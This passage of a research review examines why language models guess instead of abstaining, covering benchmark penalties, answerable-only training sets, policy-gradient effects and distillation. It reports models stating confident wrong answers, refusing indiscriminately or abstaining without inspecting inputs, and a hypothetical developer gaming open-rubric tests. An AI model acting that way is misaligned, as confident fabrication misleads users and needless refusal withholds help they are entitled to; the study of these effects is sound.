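The three-way reward and the larger penalty both make abstaining the better choice, but RLCR doesn't. It rewards a guess that the model labels as 30% likely to be right, and penalises the same guess if the model labels it as certain. Even a guess honestly labelled as 5% likely to be right earns slightly more than an abstention.

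RLCR is more flexible than the three-way reward because someone can choose a confidence cut-off later and turn answers below it into abstentions. But a pipeline that removes the confidence statements will pass the guesses on to the next model. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" is part of the answer, so it is harder to remove by accident.

### How large should the penalty be?

An obvious objection to all these penalties is that their size is arbitrary. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of penalty can matter. It introduced a benchmark of the same name from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law and health. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

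When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Scores have since risen a lot. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

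Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1, 54 to 46, although it gets fewer questions right. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right, the highest accuracy of any model listed, so its score means that it gets about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini a hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right; the rest are partial answers or abstentions. From that rate and its score, Gemini gets about 59% right and 5% wrong.

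| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Gemini scores higher if the penalty is larger. Which ranking is better depends on how the answers will be used. Someone looking for ideas to check might prefer Fable, while someone who won't check the answers should probably prefer Gemini. Setting the penalty to zero is just as arbitrary as setting it to 1, and harder to defend when errors do harm.

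Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, had a similar profile. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that it had the highest score so far because it answered more questions correctly, not because it hallucinated little. (Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions in its place.) Anthropic describes a smaller change in a related model. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gets more of them right and more of them wrong. Its net score is slightly lower, but an accuracy benchmark would show an improvement.

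A model can also be too cautious. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on the main score. With so few errors, it could only miss the top three by answering fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Open rubrics address the arbitrariness of any single penalty by testing several. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A developer could train a model to abstain whenever a prompt states a penalty and to guess the rest of the time. That model would do well on every open-rubric test and still hallucinate in ordinary use, so tests also need questions without a stated penalty.

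Some users want answers, but forcing GPT-5-mini to guess added nearly ten wrong answers for each extra right one, and few people would want such guesses without a warning. A hedged guess is often more useful than a confident answer or a refusal. Someone asking for a date, for example, might be glad to hear "probably in the 1840s". Grading that recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't reward hedged guesses properly, and Kalai and colleagues say that benchmarks should find a way to do so.

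### Errors that grading doesn't explain

The incentive to guess can't fully explain hallucination, because some errors come from how a model represents text. In Kalai and colleagues' own example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models read text as tokens rather than letters, regardless of how benchmarks are scored.

Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. Authors, publishers and other researchers usually mention a publication several times, so few references should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database does. This is consistent with their bound, which only gives a minimum error rate, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few hallucinations.

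The difference between OpenAI's two small models also counts against a purely incentive-based account. OpenAI developed gpt-5-thinking-mini while right-or-wrong benchmarks still dominated, yet the model abstains on half of SimpleQA. So developers can reduce guessing before the leaderboards change, if they accept slightly lower accuracy. It remains unclear how much faster they would do so if the main benchmarks penalised errors, because Kalai and colleagues compared ways of scoring existing models and didn't observe how developers respond.

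## Training sets in which every question has an answer

A pipeline can remove abstention even if nobody forces the teacher to answer. If its builders keep only questions that have a known answer, declining is never the right response. The Amazon team's filter, which removes "likely unanswerable" conversations, has this effect, as do collections of competition problems chosen because a program can check the answers. Builders of reading tests did the same by hand long before models wrote training data.

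### A reading test with no trick questions

SQuAD 1.1, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has 87,599 training questions, each paired with a paragraph that contains the answer. A system has to pick out the words that answer the question. Because they are always there, it can do well by picking whatever looks most relevant, without checking that the paragraph supports that answer. Other datasets have only answerable questions because the unanswerable ones were removed. The workers who wrote questions for NewsQA had seen only a summary of each article, so 9.5% of their questions turned out to be unanswerable, and the builders left those out.

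Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid people to write 53,775 questions about paragraphs that didn't contain the answers. Each paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. One question was about the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, which the paragraph mentions but doesn't name. The Bald Eagle Protection Act, mentioned just after the treaty, looks like the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues combined these questions with the existing SQuAD questions to make SQuAD 2.0.

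The best system tested scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. People scored 91.2 and 89.5. A program that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0. When systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer in the passage.

The fall from 85.8 to 66.3 understates the problem with SQuAD 1.1, because Rajpurkar and colleagues retrained the systems on unanswerable questions and tuned a threshold for abstaining. Even then, the systems had trouble recognizing when a question had no answer. A system trained only on SQuAD 1.1 always gives an answer, so it would score zero on the 48.9% of test questions that have none. Even if it still scored 85.8 on the rest, its total would be about 44, less than the 48.9 it would get by never answering.

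Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier than those in SQuAD 2.0. The best system scored 83.0 and 89.6 on data built with two automatic methods, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. A student trained on synthetic data may therefore learn to recognise the program's edits instead of noticing that information is missing. Generated questions can still be useful for training. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes a 2019 system that trained on them and scored 83 on SQuAD 2.0, though it also used BERT, a newer language model, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

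### Maths problems with a piece missing

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how reinforcement learning on answerable problems affects abstention. They prompted OpenAI's o3-mini to make problems unanswerable in DeepScaleR, a set of 40,307 maths problems, mostly from competitions. The model could delete a key condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, make the question about something the problem never mentioned, or delete the question itself. For example, "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" became "the set of some positive integers". The model could leave a problem unchanged if every edit would be too obvious. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged about 87% of o3-mini's edits successful, compared with 67% for GPT-4o.

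Shi and colleagues trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Training on the original problems nearly eliminated abstention anyway. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before training and on 8% afterwards. In some cases the rate fell by more than 80%. But the models' average abstention rates before training were only 0 to 20%, so a large relative fall can be a small one in percentage points.

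### Why abstentions die out

A single training problem is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a model abstains with probability a and, when it answers, is right with probability p. A right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is

J = (1 − a)p.

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that Shi and colleagues used, changes the model in the direction that raises J. Write a = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is a number that training can move up or down. Then

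dJ/dx = −p · a(1 − a).

The gradient is negative whenever the model sometimes abstains and has any chance of being right, so every step makes abstention less likely. Suppose the model abstains 30% of the time (a = 0.3), 20% of its answers are right (p = 0.2), and each step moves x by ten times the gradient. The first gradient is −0.042, so x falls from −0.85 to −1.27 and the probability of abstaining falls from 30% to 22%. That probability is 9% after five steps, 5% after ten and about 1% after fifty. By then the model almost always answers, although four out of five of its answers are wrong.

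The calculation is for a problem in the training set. The habit spreads to other questions because the same weights handle all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give an approximation for this. A training step changes x on another question j by

η Σᵢ Pᵢ ⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩,

where η is the step size, Pᵢ is the push from training question i, and the bracket measures how similarly the two questions depend on the model's weights. With n attempts at each question, the average push is (n − 1) · a(1 − a) times the difference in reward between abstaining and answering. For the problem above and eight attempts, that is 7 × 0.21 × (−0.2), or about −0.29. If an unanswerable question depends on the weights in a similar way, the push makes abstaining less likely there too, even though the model never trained on it.

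### One unanswerable problem in ten

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with edited ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a reward. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart would earn 0.1 on average by always abstaining and 0.9p by always answering, where p is the fraction of answerable problems it solves. Always abstaining would therefore earn more only if the model solved fewer than one in nine of the answerable problems. To gain from the mixture, a model generally has to abstain mainly on problems that have something wrong with them.

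Three of the four models learned to do this. The table compares training on answerable problems alone with training on the mixture. The last column is a simple average over five maths tests.

| Model | Abstains on UMWP | Abstains on edited problems | Abstains on SelfAware | Accuracy on answerable maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
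| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

This puts Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct well above the 30% it started with on UMWP. People wrote or checked the UMWP questions, so the models weren't only recognising o3-mini's style of editing. The models lost little accuracy on average, but the losses were uneven. On a set of 40 competition problems, the four models lost between 3 and 10 points, while on MATH-500, a broader test, the three Qwen models lost nothing.

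Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but abstained about 90% of the time when 30% were. The factor a(1 − a) may explain this. A model that almost never abstains produces almost no abstentions for the training to reward, and more unanswerable problems give it more chances to produce one. Larger shares also made some models less accurate on answerable problems. At 50%, average accuracy on these problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

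The transfer to SelfAware is harder to interpret. Its questions are factual ones without a knowable answer, such as where all aliens are located, and Shi and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all five tests with answerable questions were maths tests. A model that said "I don't know" to every question outside maths would score 100% on SelfAware, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models recognised which questions were unanswerable. Some of the training problems were also mislabelled. If 13% of the edits failed, about 520 of every 4,000 "unanswerable" problems still had an answer, and training rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" to problems it might have solved.

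"I don't know" isn't always the best reply to an incomplete problem either. In the payphone example, the last 20 minutes cost 20 cents each, so the call costs $4 plus sixteen times the missing opening price. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) prefers conditional answers like this, or a request for the missing figure, to a generic refusal. Shi and colleagues' reward would score both replies 0. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters for abstaining and also for identifying what was missing. It improved at both while still performing well on answerable questions. A generic refusal can't earn the second reward, so improvement at identifying what was missing is a better sign than abstention alone that the model found the gap.

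### Reasoning models on twenty datasets

*AbstentionBench* goes beyond maths problems, combining 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events too recent for the model. Others leave out necessary context or don't make clear what the user wants. For example, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Another language model judges whether it abstained, and those judgements agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

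Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. On the benchmark, two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from. They did worse at abstaining even in maths and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. Raising s1.1's thinking limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and fell on another.

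The policy-gradient argument doesn't directly explain the 24% drop, because both of these models learned to reason by imitating written solutions. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model with a version released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, while the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, reduced it. Questions with missing context were an exception, because abstention on them had already dropped sharply during fine-tuning. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the fine-tuning data may have contained few such questions. If so, their scarcity was enough to teach the model to answer them.

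Making models larger hardly helped. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. A system prompt describing when to abstain worked better, for both ordinary and reasoning models, without significantly increasing unnecessary abstentions. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Questions about later events

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on news from August to December 2025, after their training data ended. Ordinary chat models declined 24.5% of the questions. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning declined 16.7%, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on its written reasoning declined 8.15%.

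These averages cover different sets of models, so it is fairer to compare each reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart. All four distilled models declined less often than their counterparts, whose rate of declining averaged 26.7%. The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. The counterparts of the three models trained this way had a lower average rate, 20.1%, and one of the three declined more often after training (23.9%, up from 15.7%).

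Some of these questions can be guessed, so declining isn't always the best response. One asks which illness could be more severe in the US because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters declined 0.4% of the questions, and its counterpart declined 24.4%. If an answer counts as right when it contains the correct one, the distilled model got 23.0% right and its counterpart 19.6%. So for every hundred questions, the distilled model answered 24 more than its counterpart did, giving three or four more right answers and about 20 more wrong ones.

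Training a model to reason doesn't always make it answer more. The smaller versions of s1.1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, declined 77% of these questions. They also declined 74% of questions about 2023, a year their training data covered, so they seem to refuse indiscriminately. This conflicts with the *AbstentionBench* result, in which the 32-billion-parameter version abstained less than its counterpart. The difference may be due to size, or to the prompt, since Kini and colleagues asked for only the exact answer, which is awkward for a model trained to write long solutions.

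### A lost ability or a lost habit?

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to detect that it was unanswerable, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The second failure should be easier to fix, because the model only has to regain the habit of saying "I don't know", not the ability to detect unanswerable questions.

Several results suggest that models answer out of habit. Reasoning models on *AbstentionBench* often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer. Prompts can also restore abstention quickly. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested robot controllers on instructions that they shouldn't simply carry out. A defensive prompt raised average abstention from about 12% to 82% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 19% to 92% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Such gains are evidence that a model can tell which instructions are unsound, but only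 if it still carries out the sound ones.

The payphone experiment made Qwen3-4B abstain more even on questions in history and graduate-level science. When Li and Gu put the opening price back and trained on the complete problem instead, the abstention rate was 46%, about where it started. The gain therefore came from the missing price. One missing price could hardly have taught the model to detect gaps in graduate-level science, so it must have been able to detect many of them already. Training on the incomplete problem also lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 90.6% to 87.1%.

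Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and deliberately rewarded it for claiming, without proof, that a statement followed from the rules. In some runs, it learned to make the claim almost regardless of whether it was true. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before this training could still read the right answer afterwards, so the reward had changed what the model claimed without erasing the information. The experiment tested bluffing on logic puzzles, and the result may not hold for abstention in ordinary reasoning training.

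Other evidence suggests that models sometimes don't notice that a problem can't be answered. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 some problems that lacked a necessary fact and others that didn't ask a question. In the examples with a missing fact, the model discussed the gap and tried to fill it. In those without a question, it made one up in the first paragraph of its reasoning and solved that, with no sign of doubt. *AbstentionBench* argues that prompting doesn't fix a more basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

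Loss of habit is the better explanation when the question is visibly missing information, but it is less convincing when the model never learned the relevant fact. The matter remains unsettled because none of these studies measured how well a model detects missing information before and after ordinary reasoning training on answerable problems.

### Recent models

Tests from late 2026 suggest that the newest models often abstain when the format allows it, sometimes far too readily. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land, and can answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. On questions where that was correct, Claude Opus 5.5 gave it in 35 of 36 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 36, while the older Gemini 3 Flash gave it in only 5. But Astra also gave it in 38.8% of runs on questions that required recognising something in the images, compared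 with 4.2% for Opus 5.5. In those runs, Astra usually hadn't opened an image.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was on the list, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36% and 49%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, though it should have raised it much more. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

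In one test, a model can discover that satellite images are insufficient by looking at them, but in the other, it has to know the right answer or rule out every listed option to notice that the right answer is missing. How often a model abstains is therefore a poor measure of whether it abstains on the right questions. It's also unclear from these results whether unanswerable training problems made the difference, because the companies don't publish the models' training data.

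## Copying a teacher that knows more than the student

No model can solve a maths problem with a missing number, but a teacher may be able to answer a factual question that its student can't. Suppose a large model correctly names the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the title never appeared in a small model's earlier training data. The large model's answer is honest, but training the small model to copy it teaches the small model to guess. A filter for wrong answers won't remove this example, because the answer is right.

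### Schulman's argument

The Han Solo question comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to use that graph. If the fine-tuning data include an answer that is already in the graph, such as the genre of *Star Wars*, the model learns to report what it knows. If the answer isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know. Schulman expected synthetic data to have the same effect, so that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more.

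Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may simply memorise it, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or the model may generalise and learn to make things up. Conversely, a student may copy the teacher's "I don't know" on a question that the student could have answered.

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a similar argument about models that imitate people. Let h be something the demonstrator knows and the student doesn't. The student imitates best by giving each response x with probability

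P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

This amounts to sampling a value of h from the student's own probability distribution, then acting as if it had observed that value. Suppose the teacher always states people's birthplaces correctly and confidently, and for a certain person the student assigns 50% probability to Lyon, 30% to Paris and 20% to Nice. The student minimises its training loss by naming each city with that probability, always as confidently as the teacher. Any probability it gives to "I'm not sure" raises the loss, because the teacher never outputs that answer.

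The same applies to skills. In Gao's example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator too rarely.

One reader of Goldberg's essay objected by pointing to OpenAI's InstructGPT research, in which models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the original models and models trained further with reinforcement learning. Another thought the argument might fail if fine-tuning updates the whole network, because the model could then learn the new fact. The first objection doesn't rule out the mechanism, since fine-tuning could reduce hallucination overall even if the unfamiliar part of the data increases it. The second depends on how readily models learn new facts through fine-tuning.

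### Learning facts the model didn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers, using training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

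The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when it did best on a separate set of questions, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown facts made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had memorised everything, and the unknown facts had become harmful. Across all the runs, accuracy on new questions roughly followed

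accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4 points. The measured accuracy on such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

So the model can learn new facts, as the second objection supposed, but the harm grows as it learns them. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the original model had always got right fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Over the same period, accuracy on unknown test facts rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

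Schulman's prediction was about questions the model can't answer, but most of the damage here was to facts it knew. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to produce answers without drawing on its knowledge. In support, they found that training on one kind of question, such as where a place is, also lowered accuracy on other kinds, such as who founded a company. But some of the errors may have another cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model could then give a new answer to the wrong question without having learned a general habit of guessing.

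The experiment used only one model and short factual questions, but it suggests some precautions for synthetic data. Developers can stop training early, remove the facts the student doesn't know, or relabel them "I don't know". Relabeling also prevented the fall in accuracy. Keeping only the facts the student is surest of isn't ideal, because training on facts the model always got right gave an accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for facts it sometimes got right.

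### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a more specific prediction. A model can't work out the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The best single response to all of them is

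P* = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target or reward for example i, and L is the training loss. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess", and predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever it met an unfamiliar question.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the right answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second set differed only in that the right answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. Both models favored the right answer on familiar test questions. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four options, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

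The same thing happened in reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options averaged 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored 0. These results suggest that reinforcement learning, which Schulman and Goldberg both recommended as a remedy for guessing, works only if the reward makes abstaining better than a blind guess.

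For synthetic data, this means that a student can learn to guess even if its teacher never guesses. Suppose the earlier teacher, which abstained on 400 of 1,000 questions, is used to train a smaller student that knows the answers to 350 of the remaining 600. If the pipeline drops the abstentions, the student's only unfamiliar examples are the other 250 questions, all with confident answers, so it learns to answer confidently when it doesn't know. If the pipeline keeps the abstentions, and the student doesn't know those answers either, 400 of its 650 unfamiliar examples have "I don't know" as the answer. A student that can't tell the two groups apart would then abstain on about 62% of unfamiliar questions and guess on the rest. Some guessing remains because the teacher abstains only on questions it can't answer itself, and the student knows less than the teacher.

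### True text and familiar text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extends the comparison to longer answers, such as biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers fine-tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters on either Wikipedia text or text that the model itself had written. They split the model's text into single claims and filtered these either by checking them against Wikipedia or by using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. If no claims passed the filter, they replaced the text with a refusal.

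Training on the model's own text, filtered by the probe, produced more accurate answers than training on Wikipedia text for all three models on all three subjects. On plot summaries, 47.4% of Llama 2's claims were correct before training, compared with 25.8% after training on Wikipedia and 59.2% after training on its own filtered text. Both trained versions made about nine or ten claims per answer and refused about 7% of the time, so the difference in accuracy between them was not due to one saying less.

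Filtering matters too. When the researchers kept claims from the model's own text at random, training on them beat training on Wikipedia in only six of the nine comparisons. The probe usually worked better than checking claims against Wikipedia, though only by 0.1 points on Llama 2's plot summaries. It did so despite letting through more false claims, possibly because it also removes claims that happen to be true but that the model had no good grounds for making.

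With the best method, the accuracy of Mistral 7B's biographies rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the number of claims in each fell from 63 to about 10, and refusals rose from 1% to 29%. Much of the lost detail comes from the design of the experiment, because the researchers had shortened all the training texts to make the comparison fair.

### A teacher that can see the solution

The gap in knowledge is easiest to study when teacher and student are the same model and only the teacher sees the solution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined this arrangement in on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and at each token the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens. Training then pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

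Σₜ KL( π(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) ‖ π(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, z) ).

Here x is the question, y is the student's answer, and z is the extra material that only the teacher sees. KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second and is zero when they match. In this research, each answer ends with a stated confidence between 0 and 1, so the student copies the teacher's confidence along with its reasoning.

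Zhang and colleagues proved three propositions about this set-up. The first concerns what the student can know. Let μ(x) be the chance that an answer is right given only the question, and μ_T(x, z) the chance given the extra material as well. If the material says anything more about whether the answer is right, no rule that sees only x can always reproduce μ_T. The best it can do is to state μ(x), which leaves an average squared error of

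E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)] > 0.

A lack of information doesn't by itself make the student overconfident. Suppose the material that only the teacher sees shows half the time that the answer is certainly right, and half the time that it has only a 20% chance of being right. The student's best estimate is 60%, which is 40 points away from the teacher's probability every time. But 60% is the correct average, so a student that learned this estimate would be calibrated.

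The second proposition is that the teacher is less uncertain about how to solve the problem. If A is the written solution and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, then

E[H(A | X, Z)] < H(A | X)

whenever the extra material is informative about A. If there are four equally likely solutions and the material rules out two, entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that copying this teacher makes the student's own probabilities artificially sharp. That is plausible, but the inequality covers only the teacher. Suppose a certain next step has a 90% probability under one piece of extra material and 10% under another, and both are equally common. A student that can't tell which applies minimises its average loss by giving the step 50%, so it stays uncertain.

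The third proposition explains why the errors should lean towards overconfidence. Developers choose material that helps the teacher, such as correct solutions, so that

E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0.

The proof is short because it assumes that the material never lowers the teacher's average success on a question and raises it on some. But the effect can be large. If a student solves 31% of problems alone and 95% when it can see the solution, a confidence target that matches the teacher's accuracy is 64 points too high for the student.

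### Did overconfidence get worse?

Zhang and colleagues used two forms of on-policy distillation to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice chemistry questions. In SDFT, the teacher sees a worked solution from the dataset, and in SDPO, it sees one of the student's successful attempts. The table also includes their fix, which corrects the confidence the student copies.

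| Training | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 |
| SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 |
| SDFT with repair | 38.2% | 50.0% | −11.8 |
| SDPO | 93.5% | 80.6% | 12.9 |
| SDPO with repair | 77.0% | 80.3% | −3.3 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised mean confidence but raised accuracy more, so the gap between them shrank from 58.7 points to 48.1 under SDFT and to 12.9 under SDPO. The gap also shrank for a second model, Olmo-3-7B, and for both models on a task that involved choosing software tools. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless say that distillation makes overconfidence worse. Out of every 1,000 chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B got 690 wrong before training and 509 wrong after SDFT. A user would see fewer errors, though the model would probably state them more confidently.

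The claim is better supported on tasks the model didn't train on. When Zhang and colleagues trained on tools and tested on chemistry, or the reverse, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in all four cases, though by less than a point in three of them. In the fourth, Olmo's confidence on chemistry rose from 83% to 90% while its accuracy fell by about a point, as one would expect if confidence transfers to new subjects more easily than ability.

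Distillation can also make stated confidence less useful for deciding when to abstain. Before training, a right answer from Qwen3-8B on the tool task had a 39.6% chance of having a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. SDFT reduced this to 8.5%, because the model then stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer. On chemistry, SDFT raised the figure from 30.7% to 38.7%.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining overconfidence comes from the teacher's view of the solution, since the model started out badly overconfident. An ordinary reinforcement learning method, in which no teacher sees a solution, left a slightly larger calibration error in chemistry than SDPO did (0.169 against 0.157). Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

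Zhang and colleagues also found high confidence in many commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, got 71.9% of the chemistry questions right with a mean confidence of 99.7%. But Claude Opus 4.6's mean confidence matched its accuracy of 83.8%, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. Companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether distillation explains the difference, and all three models now have successors.

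### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The repair keeps the teacher's reasoning and discards its confidence. The student attempts each question K times without seeing the solution, and a program checks the answers. The new confidence target is the student's success rate,

μ̂(x) = (1/K) Σₖ R(x, aₖ),

where R is 1 if attempt aₖ is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of eight attempts succeed, the target is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues write this number into the student's answer and also into the teacher's prompt, which would otherwise usually show a confidence near 1. They repeat the measurement during training, so the target rises as the student improves. SDPO already samples several attempts per question, so the repair adds little work there.

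The repair reduced the calibration error in chemistry from 0.486 to 0.266 for SDFT and from 0.157 to 0.141 for SDPO, with almost no change in accuracy. With SDFT, it overcorrected and left the model underconfident by 11.8 points. Some of what the model learned also did not carry over to new subjects. When Qwen3-8B was trained on tools and tested on chemistry, the repair lowered its mean confidence from 96% to 33%, but the model was no better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

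On chemistry questions, the repair avoided the drop in accuracy seen with RLCR, the method that rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. RLCR had a similar calibration error, but its accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its developers reported no such drop in their own tests, so the drop may depend on the task or the settings.

Many synthetic datasets have no answer key. For these, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting how often the student's attempts match an answer from the teacher, which was given the extra material. In chemistry this worked almost as well as using an answer key, with a calibration error of 0.271. A student that gives the same wrong answer eight times then gets a target of 0, whereas measuring agreement among its own answers would give 1. But if the teacher is wrong, the student is trained to give low confidence to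 a correct answer.

### Hard and soft labels

Unlike a hard label, a soft label gives each possible answer k a probability qₖ, and the student minimises

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the student's own probability. If a teacher thinks a treaty has a 60% chance of dating from 1848 and a 40% chance of dating from 1849, the hard label is 1848 and the loss pushes the student towards 100% for that date. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the student also gives it 60%. Soft labels therefore preserve doubt that hard labels erase.

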